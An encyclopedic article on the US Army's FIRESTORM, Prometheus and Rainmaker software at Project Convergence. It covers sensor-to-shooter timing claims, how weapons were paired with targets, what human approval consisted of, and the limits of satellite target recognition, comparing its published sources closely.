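# FIRESTORM, Prometheus and Rainmaker in the US Army's Project Convergence

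## The 2020 experiment and the place of each program in it

FIRESTORM, Prometheus and Rainmaker are three software programs that the US Army developed to shorten the time between detecting a target and ordering fire on it. Prometheus searched satellite images and other sensor data for targets. FIRESTORM, short for "FIRES Synchronization to Optimize Responses in Multi-Domain Operations", recommended which weapon should engage a target. Rainmaker was meant to let otherwise incompatible military systems exchange data. Different parts of the Army built them, and they became known together because all three appeared in 2020 at the first Project Convergence, a field experiment in the Arizona desert. The Army tried Rainmaker separately that year and used other systems to carry the data for the live fire, so the three programs did not form a single working chain.

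### Project Convergence

Project Convergence is a series of large experiments in which the Army connects sensors, command posts and weapons. Army Futures Command, which the Army created in 2018 to speed up modernization, ran it from the beginning. Its commander, Gen. John Murray, announced the project on September 10, 2020, when the first event was already under way, as Reinier (2020) reported in *Campaign of learning*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Project Convergence* (2022) describes the project as the Army's part in Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon plan to connect all the services' sensors and weapons in one network.

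Murray told reporters for Defense News' *Inside Project Convergence* (2020) that the idea for the project grew out of Project Quarterback, an effort to pair automatic target recognition with future combat vehicles. Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman, who led the Army's combat vehicle modernization team, described that effort to Murray over the winter, and Murray concluded that the same approach should cover far more than vehicles. Coffman later directed the 2020 event at Yuma Proving Ground, an Army test range.

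Sources differ on the size of the event. The Congressional Research Service gives about 500 personnel. Murray also told Defense News that roughly 500 people were there, but said that most of them were collecting data, that the operation itself was the size of a platoon (a few dozen soldiers), and that it linked less than a handful of sensors and weapons. Lacdan (2020), in *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise*, reported more than 800 soldiers and civilians. Schauer (2020), in *Project Convergence a generational shift for Army*, reported more than 900 visiting support personnel at various points over six weeks. The higher figures may include everyone who passed through.

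The sources also disagree about when the exercise ended. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Project Convergence* (2020) dates it from August 11 to September 1, and the 2022 update keeps those dates. Reinier gives August 11 to September 18, and Lacdan also has it ending on September 18. Koester's *Army Senior Leaders Gather at Yuma to Witness First-Year Outcomes* (2020) describes six weeks that culminated in demonstrations for senior visitors on September 21 and 23. The experiment itself most plausibly ended on September 18, with the demonstrations following. An end on September 1 would leave only three weeks instead of Koester's six, and Schauer's article includes an Army photograph of a drone returning from testing at the event on September 15.

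Later editions were much larger. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2021 live-fire events ran from October 12 to November 10 at several US installations. They involved about 7,000 personnel and 107 technologies, and included the other services. The Army planned the 2022 edition around allied forces. GovConWire's *How the Army’s Project Convergence Is Driving CJADC2 Progress* (2024) lists the 2024 edition, Capstone 4, as the fourth major gathering; Gray (2024), in *Network capability provides successful start to Project Convergence Capstone 4*, counted more than 4,000 participants. According to Defense One's *Army’s latest networked-warfare experiment ‘took back’ Fort Irwin* (2025), Capstone 5, in March and April 2025, was the first to put all the forces into a single scenario, the recapture of Fort Irwin in California. A second mission stretched across the Indo-Pacific.

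The organizer has since changed. The Army deactivated Futures Command on October 2, 2025 and merged it with its training command, according to Breaking Defense's *Army sunsets Futures Command, activates Transformation, Training Command* (2025). A successor within the merged organization, Futures and Concepts Command, held its activation ceremony on February 12, 2026 (U.S. Army, 2026). Its head directed Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (2026) scheduled the experiment for July 20 to 29 and called it the largest in the program's history. About 10,000 soldiers took part, chiefly to test a prototype named Next Generation Command and Control, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026).

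### What the Army was trying to shorten

Army officials said in 2020 that they had cut sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. C4ISRNET (2020), whose reporter watched the demonstration on September 23, defines this as the time from the collection of sensor data to the order for a weapon to engage, which excludes the projectile's flight. Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds* instead measures until the artillery opened fire, which would add the time the crew needed to act on the order.

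Some of those minutes go into choosing which available weapon should engage which target. This weapon-target pairing was FIRESTORM's job. Others go into moving information between systems that store it in different forms. A soldier at Yuma gave Breaking Defense a small example (*Pushing Data ‘From Space To Mud’*). The terminal that relayed satellite data gave positions as eight-digit grid coordinates, but the Army's software for directing artillery, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), used ten digits. Until a software patch arrived, an operator had to "add a zero" by hand.

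A data fabric is supposed to make that kind of repair unnecessary. It is a layer of shared standards and software interfaces that lets otherwise incompatible systems exchange data. Rainmaker was the Army laboratory version. Breaking Defense's *Project Rainmaker* distinguishes it from the network the Army assembled for the 2020 shots, which was a one-off connection between a few selected systems.

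Most of what the Army brought to Yuma was at an early stage. Murray said in September 2020 that there were "almost no programs of record at Yuma", and Coffman told C4ISRNET that FIRESTORM was not one. A program of record is a formally approved project with its own line in the defense budget. Murray and Hagner (2021) explain in *Project Convergence* that the Army did this deliberately, to try technologies together before writing them into the requirements of a program of record. The earlier Future Combat Systems effort had fixed its requirements first and counted on the technology to mature in time.

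The Pentagon rates a technology's maturity by technology readiness levels, on a scale from 1 to 9. The Department of Defense (2010) defines level 1 as basic principles observed and reported, level 3 as an experimental proof of concept, level 6 as a prototype demonstration in a relevant environment, and level 9 as a system proven in real missions. Murray and Hagner write that FIRESTORM rose from level 3 to level 6 at Yuma, which would still make it a prototype. Three levels is a large jump for five weeks, and the rating comes from the command that ran the experiment.

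### The first engagement of September 23

On September 23 the Army brought reporters to Yuma to watch a series of live-fire engagements set in 2035. In the scenario, which Coffman later described at a briefing covered by The Washington Times (2020), an unnamed country had invaded its neighbor and set up air defenses, long-range weapons and command posts. The Army would first break through the outer defenses, then destroy the remaining long-range systems, and finally send in ground vehicles. The opening shot, part of the first phase, was aimed at anti-aircraft missile launchers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield*.

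First, satellites in low Earth orbit, which the Army did not own, took images of the battlefield. Willie Nelson, who led Futures Command's work on space, said that his team could request data on a particular area and get it back quickly, but that people still tasked the military and intelligence satellites. He told C4ISRNET (2020) that the Army had used a mix of government and commercial satellites over the six weeks, but would not say which ones.

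The satellites sent images to Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State, more than 1,300 miles from Yuma. The Army had set up a stand-in there for the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN), a not-yet-built ground station for data from satellites and other sensors. An intelligence battalion from the Army's Multi-Domain Task Force, a unit for long-range operations, managed the stand-in.

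The Prometheus software then processed the images, picked out likely targets and produced targeting data, including coordinates. Its accuracy was still improving, and in some of the engagements at Yuma operators sent a drone to look at a potential target before going further.

The two eyewitness accounts differ on what happened next. C4ISRNET reports that the targeting data went on to Yuma, without mentioning anyone at Lewis-McChord who released it. Aviation Week reports that a human operator at the TITAN stand-in sent a target data message. Both can be true if Prometheus prepared the data and the operator sent it. The difference bears on how much of the chain was automatic, and Aviation Week's version fits better with Breaking Defense's description of a system that was "only partially automated".

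Communications satellites carried the message to Arizona. The Army relied on its usual military satellites for this, but it also tried commercial ones during the experiment, including SpaceX's Starlink. At Yuma, the data entered the Tactical Assault Kit, map software that shows the positions of friendly and enemy forces. New threats appeared on the map automatically, so no one had to plot the target.

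FIRESTORM ran inside the same map software. For the new target, it recommended the Extended Range Cannon Artillery, a prototype self-propelled howitzer with a longer barrel, based on factors such as the terrain, the available weapons and their distance from the target. The recommendation appeared on a screen, and nothing had yet been sent to the gun.

Software had identified the target and proposed the weapon, and the operators at Yuma approved the shot. Maj. Gen. John George, whose command oversaw the Army's research laboratories, told Osborn (2020), in *AI-Accelerated Attack*, that FIRESTORM did not pull the trigger and that the operator decided which weapon fired. The order and the targeting data then went to the cannon, which fired at a target 40 kilometers away. C4ISRNET reported that less time passed between identifying the target and sending the order than the projectile needed to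 reach the target. The article does not say whether the round hit.

There is some doubt about FIRESTORM's part in this shot. Aviation Week reports that a "fire command" for the cannon was processed at Yuma, but does not specify by whom or what, and names FIRESTORM only from the second phase onward. In a plan that Janes quoted during the event, Prometheus passes target information to the cannon with no intermediate step. However, the sequence that C4ISRNET published in October, after an interview with Nelson, puts FIRESTORM between the map and the operator. The same reporter wrote both C4ISRNET articles, so they are not independent, but they are the more detailed accounts, and a summary could easily have left the step out.

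Nelson said that the team had run through the chain more than 350 times over the six weeks and that the result was no "trick shot". He did not say how many of those runs ended with a weapon firing. The September 23 demonstration went less smoothly after its opening. In the second phase, the cannon hit a rocket launcher about 56 kilometers away, but one Gray Eagle drone lost its communication link while passing target data to another, and the munition missed. Roque (2020), who attended for Janes, reported multiple misfires and growing questions about whether the network was the single point of failure. Coffman conceded that the network, which the Army had built for the event, would not be enough at a larger scale.

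Other programs besides Prometheus looked for targets. C4ISRNET reported that a Gray Eagle drone carried both Dead Center, which ran on board to identify threats, and software from Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyze drone video with AI, so that the Army could compare the two.

### Why there were two sites

The long detour through Washington State resulted from how the Army had split the work, which Coffman explained in an interview for Breaking Defense's *A Slew To A Kill*. FIRESTORM, at Yuma, linked sensors to weapons for divisions (formations of 10,000 soldiers or more) and smaller units. The hub at Lewis-McChord tested the coordination of fire across a whole theater of war, which the Army would need for the long-range missiles it was planning. The two used some of the same data sources, and both added to the shared map that troops saw on their screens.

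The hub had its own candidate for pairing weapons with targets, a program called SHOT (Synchronized High OPTEMPO Targeting). Nelson told C4ISRNET that SHOT would do for long-range precision weapons what FIRESTORM did for shorter-range ones. This probably explains why Murray had said before the demonstration that software at the Lewis-McChord command hub would calculate the best weapon, while reporters on the day saw FIRESTORM do so in Arizona.

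The first engagement involved both levels, with the theater hub finding the target and a weapon at Yuma firing on it. Nelson expected real operations to look similar because the Army would not, at least at first, have a TITAN station beside every artillery battalion. It would have to process satellite data at a higher headquarters and then send it forward. The battalion's commander would then have a target and little time to choose among the several weapons within reach.

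## How FIRESTORM matched weapons to targets

FIRESTORM, the software for matching weapons to targets, came from the Armaments Center, an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey that develops weapons, ammunition and fire-control software. According to C4ISRNET's *Inside the Army’s futuristic test of its battlefield artificial intelligence in the desert*, Coffman said that people in New Jersey had worked on it for a couple of years and that he learned of it in July 2019. It still needed work, so the Army put scientists and money into it.

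Because the government owned the code, the Army could change it without any company's permission, and programmers did so in the field, The Washington Times reported. Murray and Hagner describe nightly code revisions during the experiment and estimate that the same work would otherwise have taken months of exchanges between laboratories.

Published accounts do not appear to name a contractor for FIRESTORM. According to Aviation Week, staff from Carnegie Mellon University sat beside Army personnel at Yuma to get the new equipment working together. The university had received a five-year contract in spring 2020 to support research on AI and autonomy. The article says the staff connected drones, a stand-in for a future scout helicopter, the radio network and the artillery, but does not list FIRESTORM. Even if the government owns FIRESTORM, contractors could have helped program it.

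### Inputs and outputs

FIRESTORM matched weapons to targets that soldiers or other programs had already found. Its choice was based on the number of other threats, the terrain and the weapons available, according to C4ISRNET. The Washington Times also lists the weather. The more detailed accounts of the demonstration say Prometheus and other recognition software identified the targets, so Federal News Network is probably simplifying when it describes FIRESTORM as identifying them too.

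Besides recommending a weapon, FIRESTORM updated the positions of friendly and enemy forces on the digital maps in command posts, vehicles and soldiers' handheld devices. Coffman told Breaking Defense that troops normally have to check several systems to get this information.

FIRESTORM also checked that several weapons were not firing at the same threat, which operators otherwise had to sort out by telephone. It favored weapons whose fire would not interfere with the airspace, according to officials interviewed for *Artificial Intelligence Helps Define Army's Future*, from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics. An artillery shell can cross the path of a friendly aircraft, so someone has to check for conflicts before the gun fires.

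FIRESTORM could also send targeting data directly to a weapon's controls. For artillery, it sent the data to AFATDS. For vehicles, it sent the data to a remote weapon station, a motorized roof gun that a gunner controls from inside the vehicle with a screen and a joystick. Because these guns already respond to electronic signals, FIRESTORM's data could turn one toward a target, a capability called "slew to cue". The gunner then looked through the sights and decided whether to fire. At Yuma, Humvees and armored trucks carried these stations as stand-ins for combat vehicles that the Army had not yet built.

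The last phase of the September 23 demonstration relied on such short-range weapons. According to Aviation Week, FIRESTORM sent the stand-in vehicles against some targets and directed soldiers to suppress others with mortars until they could hit them directly.

Ketula Patel, who managed the program at Picatinny, said in AFCEA's *FIRESTORM AI System Prepares for Joint Role* (2021) that FIRESTORM would have a narrower role with tanks. A tank commander who saw a target would engage it without the software, partly because self-defense cannot wait. If a platoon faced more targets than it could handle, FIRESTORM would call on other units' weapons. It could also warn the crew of threats beyond their line of sight.

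### In what sense it was AI

Army officials routinely called FIRESTORM artificial intelligence, but said little about the technique behind it. Murray and Hagner write that the system used "AI and machine learning" to assess the target and the friendly weapons. A machine-learning program derives its rules from examples instead of having programmers write them.

Patel instead described a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to the next question and finally to a recommendation. The first question might be whether the target is within range of the mortars and, if it isn't, the next might be whether a howitzer is free. She told AFCEA that in 2020 the system had only one "decision node", presumably one point at which it made a choice. Her team was adding many more for 2021 and wanted to check whether the larger tree gave the right recommendations.

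A single node in a decision tree could weigh several factors by scoring every available weapon on distance, terrain and the rest, then picking the highest score. The tree could also involve machine learning, because a program can build one from data. The program would need examples of good and bad pairings of weapons and targets, and no official appears to have described any. The training data that the Army described were images. C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* reports that the Army used more than 3.5 million pictures of tanks and other vehicles, which would help software recognize a target but not choose a weapon for it.

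Most likely, FIRESTORM in 2020 applied rules that people had written, and the machine learning was in the programs that supplied its targets. Some press accounts suggest otherwise. AFCEA's report on the 2020 briefing says machine learning selected the weapon, and Fox News' *New Army accelerated multi-node attack enabled by AI at Project Convergence 2020* describes comparisons against a "seemingly limitless database". Neither attributes the point to a named official, and Patel had more direct knowledge of the code.

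### Why pairing is harder than it looks

Picking the best weapon for each target in turn can waste weapons. The following example is invented and does not show how FIRESTORM's algorithm works, which the Army has not published. Gun A and rocket B can each fire once, and there are two targets. The table gives each weapon's chance of hitting each target.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gun A | 0.8 | 0.7 |
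| Rocket B | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A program that handles target 1 first assigns gun A to it, because that is the best weapon for the target. Only rocket B is left for target 2, so the expected number of hits is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. A program that plans both shots together sends the rocket at target 1 and the gun at target 2. This lowers the chance of hitting target 1 from 0.8 to 0.7 but raises the chance of hitting target 2 from 0.2 to 0.7, so the expected number of hits rises to 1.4.

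In the same case, if each crew chose the target it was most likely to hit, both would fire at target 1. Assuming the shots are independent, they would destroy it with probability 1 − (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.94, but target 2 would escape because neither crew fired at it.

Planning together is not always better, because some targets matter more than others. Suppose that target 1 is worth *w* times as much as target 2. The first plan scores 0.8*w* + 0.2 and the second scores 0.7*w* + 0.7, so the first scores higher when *w* is greater than 5. A pairing program therefore needs priorities as well as hit probabilities. Murray and Hagner write that FIRESTORM determined the priority of a target, but they do not say what standard it used.

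If ten weapons each fire once, each at a different one of ten targets, there are 3,628,800 possible plans, far too many for a person to compare under fire. It is unclear whether FIRESTORM compared whole plans. Its inputs included the number of other threats, which would have allowed it to, but Coffman describes it matching one target at a time to the best shooter.

Patel considered the choice of weapon as important as the speed, and said the aim was to find the best shooter, not just any available one. Officials had been calling the recommended weapon the "best shooter" for a year when AFCEA asked her about that benefit in 2021. She answered, "Right now, we don't have quantified data." Her team planned to run simulations in fiscal year 2022 that would give the software many targets and score the weapons it selected. The Army does not appear to have published the results.

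### The timing claims

Officials were more specific about speed. Gen. Joseph Martin, then the Army's vice chief of staff, told Inside Defense after a demonstration at Picatinny that FIRESTORM allowed decisions at a speed never seen in the history of warfare. After the Yuma event, Doug Matty, who directed the Army's Artificial Intelligence Task Force, repeated to reporters the claim that times had fallen from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Other officials and publications gave slightly different figures, and the figures did not all measure the same thing.

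| Account | Before | After | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army officials, in C4ISRNET | 20 minutes | 20 seconds | Collection of sensor data to the order to engage |
| Matty, in Federal News Network | 20 minutes | 20 seconds | Moving accurate targeting data from sensor to shooter |
| Aviation Week | About 20 minutes | 20 seconds | "Decision cycle time", not defined further |
| AFCEA, 2021 | Almost 20 minutes | 32 seconds | Relaying data back to soldiers; elsewhere in the article, decision-making time |
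| Murray and Hagner | 10 to 20 minutes | Under 30 seconds | A call for fire, meaning a request for artillery fire on a target |

The new times are close together, and the 32 seconds may come from a different run. The difference between the old times matters more, because a cut from 20 minutes to 20 seconds is a factor of 60, while a cut from 10 minutes to 30 seconds is a factor of 20. None of these accounts explains how the Army timed the older process, how many runs the new figure covers, or whether it is an average or the best case. Officials told C4ISRNET that the result depended on network quality and the number of relays the data passed through. During the experiment, Coffman told Breaking Defense only that the time had gone from "tens of minutes to seconds" and that his team was still collecting data to get an exact number, but those data do not appear to be public.

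It is also uncertain how much of the improvement was due to FIRESTORM. Some of the time saved came from other parts of the chain, which included satellites, target recognition and several communications links, although Murray and Hagner credit FIRESTORM with the whole reduction. Murray told C4ISRNET that the Army had expected to retype information between some systems but had managed to pass it from machine to machine instead. FIRESTORM presumably saved the time that people would have spent comparing weapons and telephoning one another, but no official seems to have given a separate figure for that. Observers at Yuma saw its recommendations appear almost instantly, so it was at least not delaying the rest of the chain.

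### What human approval consisted of

If the 20 seconds end with the order to the weapon, they include the time a person took to approve the shot. Coffman was firm that a person would keep that role. When Breaking Defense asked whether the AI might fire weapons by remote control as well as aim them, he said this was "nowhere on the scope".

The check differed by weapon. The gunner at a remote weapon station could see the target through the sights before firing, but an artillery crew never sees its target, so someone had to confirm beforehand that it was an enemy or a threat. According to AFCEA's account of the 2020 briefing, a person accepted the target, the software chose a weapon, and a person then confirmed the weapon's release.

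For the first approval, Matty said, the operator touched an icon on the map, looked at a thumbnail image, and either classified the object as a threat or left it as unknown. For the second, C4ISRNET reports that operators could review FIRESTORM's recommendation and send the order with a few mouse clicks.

Matty presented this as an advantage because it reduced the operator's "touch time". The operator came in only where the rules required a human, instead of following the whole process for minutes. But someone who sees a small picture and a ready-made recommendation has little information for catching a mistake. Mistakes were a real possibility, since Coffman himself called the Army's target recognition software "brittle" in Aviation Week. Operators sent drones to look at some of the targets, which would have helped. The most useful evidence would be a count of how often operators rejected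 a target or a recommended weapon, but the Army does not appear to have released one.

Murray and Hagner also state that a person always makes the decision and that this is Army policy. However, they leave for later the question of whether a human should be "in the loop", approving each engagement, or "on the loop", supervising and able to step in. They write that the Army first had to prove it could build the loop. Their position leaves more room for change than Coffman's answer did.

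### After Yuma

Officials said after the 2020 event that FIRESTORM still needed ruggedizing. For the 2021 event, Patel's team set out to connect it with about 20 other systems, including the Air Force's network for joint command and control, an Army workstation for planning air defense, and the Abrams tank. The version for Linux laptops was the most mature. The Android version, which soldiers would carry on handheld devices, had less mature algorithms.

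AFCEA's *Soldiers and Commanders to Assess FIRESTORM AI Technology* (2021) reported that soldiers would use the system for the first time that autumn. This suggests that developers and other specialists ran it in 2020. That is another reason for caution about the 20 seconds, because an ordinary unit might well be slower.

The 2021 event relied more on soldiers, according to Breaking Defense (2021). The National Interest's *The Army Has Perfected New War Tactics During Its ‘Campaign of Learning’* credits FIRESTORM with gathering and processing data there, so some of those soldiers probably used it. C4ISRNET's *At second Project Convergence, US Army experiments with joint operations* (2021) counts 27 combinations of sensors and weapons, compared with six in 2020, but this is a total for the event, not a result for FIRESTORM. The Army held no live demonstrations on the media day, so reporters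 could not watch the software work as they had the year before.

In October 2022, Lt. Gen. Thomas Todd of Futures Command announced that two AI algorithms would move into programs of record. An Army spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the Army had evaluated both at the 2021 Project Convergence event (*As Project Convergence tries new ‘tech gateways,’ 2 AI algorithms to transition*, 2022). DefenseScoop's *Army planning to transition two AI algorithms to programs of record* (2022) describes them as "sensor-to-shooter algorithms" that would help the Army identify, target and engage enemy platforms. Todd declined to say more. FIRESTORM fits that description, but so would target recognition software or another pairing program such as SHOT. FIRESTORM is a plausible candidate, but nothing public confirms that it was one of the two.

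FIRESTORM was still part of the Army's plans in December 2022. Graham (2023), in *Army developing faster, improved data 'kill chain' for lethal and non-lethal fires*, summarizes a presentation that month by Col. Rory Crooks, who led the Army's work on long-range weapons. FIRESTORM would serve brigades (formations of a few thousand soldiers) and smaller units, pairing sensors in the close fight with the best direct and indirect weapons. Above brigade level, new versions of AFATDS would help with the pairing. Coffman had given FIRESTORM a wider role in 2020, at division level and below, and Patel had hoped to extend it to joint task forces. Graham also writes that the system "will pair" sensors and weapons, which suggests that the Army had not yet put it into regular use.

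This January 2023 article appears to be the last public Army description of FIRESTORM. The Armaments Center has since built another program with a similar job, called Collaborative Networked Armaments Lethality Technology (CNALT). Kowal and Rider (2025), in *Army software enables quicker precision drone strikes against threats*, describe it as a plug-in for the Tactical Assault Kit that matches targets to attack drones based on range, target type, probability of a kill, ammunition and the drone's remaining battery life. The engineers traced it to problems they saw at the 2024 Project Convergence, and the article does not mention FIRESTORM. CNALT may have inherited code or ideas from FIRESTORM, but there is no public evidence that it did.

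FIRESTORM is also missing from Arnold, Hardin and colleagues' July 2026 survey of the center's software, *Armaments Center’s zero-defect culture embraces Agile and other modern software development approaches*. The survey covers a successor to AFATDS named the Artillery Execution Suite, a new application for mortars and a library for ballistic calculations. The Army may have ended FIRESTORM, renamed it or absorbed it into another program, and has not said which.

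## How Prometheus looked for targets in satellite data

FIRESTORM could match a weapon to a target only after the target had been found. Soldiers and drones could find targets near the front. The Army wanted Prometheus to find targets much deeper in enemy territory, which it expected to see only from space.

Artillery units relied on scout helicopters, drones and forward observers to spot targets, as Breaking Defense's *Army Tests New All Domain Kill Chain* explains. By 2020 the Army was developing missiles that could fly much farther than any of these could see, including a hypersonic weapon with a range of more than a thousand miles. Aircraft could in principle look deeper, but Nelson, who led Futures Command's space work, said the Army could not assume control of the air, at least early in a war. The Army therefore looked to satellites to find distant targets.

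However, satellites often could not send down their data until they passed over a suitable ground station, which could take hours or even days, according to C4ISRNET. An enemy launcher could fire and drive away in that time.

Analysis took more time because photographs, radar images and radio emissions each went to a different specialist. The specialists then had to compare their findings, since a blurry photograph, an indecipherable transmission and a faint radar image might each be inconclusive but together reveal a launcher. Another group then checked the targets against the commander's priorities and the available weapons. The analysts usually worked in the United States, and their satellite links and undersea cables to the front were open to attack, Breaking Defense reported.

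### What the software did

Prometheus was supposed to do most of the analysts' searching. Its main input was ordinary satellite photographs, but Nelson also wanted it to use radio emissions and synthetic aperture radar. This kind of radar sends out pulses as the satellite moves and combines the echoes into an image, and it works at night and through cloud. Radio emissions can show where a transmitter is even if nobody understands the message.

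According to Nelson, the software searched the data for anomalies and correlations, identified likely targets and produced their coordinates. He did not define these terms, but an anomaly might be a vehicle in a field that was empty the day before, and a correlation might be a radio signal from the same spot.

Some of the coordinates were less precise than they looked, because operators at Yuma added a zero by hand to eight-digit grid references. An eight-digit reference places a point within a 10-meter square, but the added zero made it look accurate to 1 meter.

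Army officials described Prometheus as machine learning, but they do not appear to have published the type of model, the training data or the error rates. It is also unclear how the software combined its sources. One model could have processed all the data together, or separate programs could have searched each kind of data before another program compared their results.

Prometheus may have worked mainly as image recognition in 2020, with limited combining of data from different sensors. Reporters described only images as the input for the Yuma demonstration. *Army Multi-Domain Intelligence*, a list of research priorities that the Army's intelligence staff issued three weeks later, on October 13, still called broader fusion of dissimilar sensors "an unmet need".

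The missing error rates matter because targets are rare. In an invented example, a program searches 100,000 patches of ground, 20 of which contain a launcher. It recognizes 90% of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the empty patches. It therefore flags 18 launchers and about 100 empty patches, so only about 15% of its detections are real.

Adding a sensor that picks up radio signals can help remove false alarms. Suppose that half of the launchers are transmitting and that a stray signal turns up in 1% of the false alarms. If the program keeps only detections that come with a signal, it reports 9 launchers and about 1 false alarm. About 90% of its detections are then real, but it misses 11 of the 20 launchers, including every one that kept its radio off. An outsider cannot judge how useful the list of targets was without knowing how the Army balanced false alarms against missed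 launchers.

### Who built it

In the most specific statement on record, Breaking Defense reported in September 2020 that the Army's Artificial Intelligence Task Force and its Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Task Force had developed Prometheus "in large part". The latter belonged to the Army's intelligence staff and led the modernization of the Army's sensors.

The Army news article *AI software prototype expedites Army sensor, shooter capabilities* (Suits, 2020) calls Prometheus a prototype for Army intelligence. It says the intelligence task force and Nelson's team, whose formal subject was positioning, navigation and timing, evaluated the software together at Yuma. C4ISRNET describes Nelson's team as an integrator of other people's work, so the task forces most likely produced the software and Nelson's team connected it to ground stations and guns.

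Prometheus may go back to an image-search program that Brig. Gen. Matthew Easley, the head of the AI task force, described in October 2019. A user could give the program surveillance images of a forest and ask it to find every tank, according to Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Will Detect Hidden Targets In 2020 Wargame* (2019). Easley said an Army program office had decided to try it and that it would go to Europe for the Defender 20 exercise. He did not name the program, but the timing is consistent with Prometheus. An official at Yuma said the Army had received its first Prometheus capability in 2019, and the Army had planned to work on satellite targeting throughout Defender 20 before the pandemic reduced the exercise.

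No named laboratory or contractor appears to be on record as the developer, though the phrases "in large part" and "received" allow for the possibility of one. Carnegie Mellon University is a possible contributor because half of the AI task force was based at the university's robotics center in Pittsburgh, but nothing public connects the university to Prometheus. Within months of its creation, the task force was running a pilot project on searching imagery for military activity, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders discuss benefits, challenges with AI systems*.

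### The live fires in Germany

Before Yuma, the Army tested the chain from satellite to gun at Grafenwoehr, a training area in Germany. *Delivering an On-Demand Sensor to Shooter Warfighting Capability* (O'Neill, 2020) describes three demonstrations in February and March 2020. The last took place on March 23, according to Army Times' *Army on path to use space sensors to help guns*.

Government and commercial satellites supplied photographs, radar images and the locations of radio emitters. The Advanced Miniaturized Data Acquisition and Dissemination Vehicle received data from the sensors. It was probably both the stand-in for TITAN that C4ISRNET mentions and the "ADV" terminal that the Army used at Joint Base Lewis-McChord later that year. Target data then passed through the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System, an existing program for coordinating long-range strikes, and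 through AFATDS. Soldiers then fired explosive shells with precision guidance fuzes from M777 towed howitzers. These fuzes steer by GPS, so a shell heads for the given coordinates whether or not a target is there.

It is unclear whether the M270 rocket launcher also fired. Breaking Defense and Army Times both report that it did. O'Neill names only the howitzer as the firing weapon, and a photograph with the article shows the launcher on display for a visiting official. The Army told Army Times that the launcher fired rounds with the guidance fuze, but that fuze fits artillery shells, not rockets, so at least that detail must be wrong. The launcher may have received target data without firing.

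Prometheus probably took part in the German event, although O'Neill does not mention it. Breaking Defense calls the event Prometheus's "first big test" and reports that Prometheus supplied targeting data, and Nelson spoke of running the satellite data through algorithms. SHOT, the program that was to choose the weapons, is less likely to have taken part, because Nelson was still saying in April that the Army would "eventually" understand how to pair sensors and shooters with AI.

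The Army also used the event to measure how quickly its existing equipment transferred data. It placed data managers at each point across Germany where one system handed data to another, and they recorded how long every transfer took. The Army could use these times in its war games and simulations in place of assumptions. Nelson stressed that the whole process, from receiving the satellite data to firing, had stayed within the theater.

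The recorded times are not public. Nelson declined to tell C4ISRNET how fast the chain ran, saying only that hours were becoming minutes. The Army said that it had "successfully sensed and hit targets" beyond line of sight, but did not give the number of shots, misses or false detections. Public information about the test therefore covers how data moved more than how well Prometheus identified targets.

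At Yuma, the Army connected Prometheus to an aircraft for the first time. The aircraft, the Gray Eagle drone, used a different network and different software from the artillery. Nelson said the same link could warn pilots of anti-aircraft launchers before they flew within range. He expected to add manned helicopters such as the Apache next.

### SHOT, the counterpart to FIRESTORM

SHOT compared the list of targets from Prometheus or another source with the available weapons. SHOT came from the C5ISR Center, an Army laboratory at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland that works on command, communications and intelligence systems.

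According to Nelson in Breaking Defense, SHOT calculated the best match from the locations and ranges, the type of target, each weapon's performance and a set of priorities that people had chosen. It then sent a plan of fire to AFATDS, where commanders could carry it out or reject it. Satellite observations would then show whether the target was destroyed, and the cycle would start over.

Of the two pairing programs, FIRESTORM showed its recommendation on the operators' map, while SHOT delivered its plan through the artillery's own software.

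SHOT may also have planned more broadly than FIRESTORM. Nelson described it as considering several threats together and finding the best weapon for each, while Coffman described FIRESTORM as matching one target at a time. The Army has not published SHOT's algorithm, so it is unknown whether SHOT compared whole plans, as in the earlier example of the gun and the rocket.

Two years later, SHOT was still a small research project. Defense News' *Army developing TITAN system to improve sensor-to-shooter timeline* (2022) reports that the Army budgeted $3.3 million for it in fiscal year 2023, compared with a request of $58 million for TITAN. Courtney Coulter, whose branch at the C5ISR Center developed SHOT, said the project's role was to provide "knowledge points" for TITAN's designers. Her team tried versions with soldiers and passed on what it learned.

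The article also describes soldiers at the time assembling targeting data with spreadsheets and sticky notes and switching between systems by hand. The fast targeting chain from Yuma had evidently not reached ordinary units by August 2022.

### How far the Army could trust the detections

C4ISRNET's *Inside the Army's futuristic test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* reports that operators at Yuma sometimes sent a drone to check Prometheus's detections in September 2020, because its accuracy was still improving. This was a sensible precaution on a test range, where the drones faced no enemy fire. In the war that Nelson described, enemy air defenses would keep drones away from the deepest targets, which were the main reason for using satellites. A second satellite or a different type of sensor would have to check those detections instead.

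Deliberate deception was a further problem. Alexander Miller, a science adviser to the Army's intelligence staff, gave the example of a tank that appears to be on water. A person would know this was probably wrong, and Miller wanted the software to be "smart enough to fact check" its data. He told Suits that the Army was still working on such measures.

This kind of check catches impossible detections, but it would miss a good decoy in a forest, where there could really be a tank. Combining sensors makes deception harder because the decoy must also look right on radar and perhaps transmit signals. But the benefit in the numerical example above depended on stray signals being unrelated to false alarms. An enemy could remove that benefit by putting a transmitter beside each decoy.

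An attacker could also tamper with the data or the software directly. Miller said that the Army had to secure the original data and examine the AI's outputs. Janes' *AUSA 2020 service leaders tackle deception attacks on AI algorithms* reports that Army scientist Jean Vettel warned of intruders entering the network and modifying the algorithm itself. In its list of priorities, the intelligence staff asked for tools that would automatically check where data had come from, and for libraries of labeled training examples seen from many angles. These requests covered Army intelligence in general, but they suggest that the Army lacked much of what it would need to train and protect a program like Prometheus.

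### What carried over into TITAN

Nelson said in October 2020 that Prometheus would become part of TITAN, the planned ground station. The Army's later announcements about TITAN describe software with a similar function but do not mention Prometheus.

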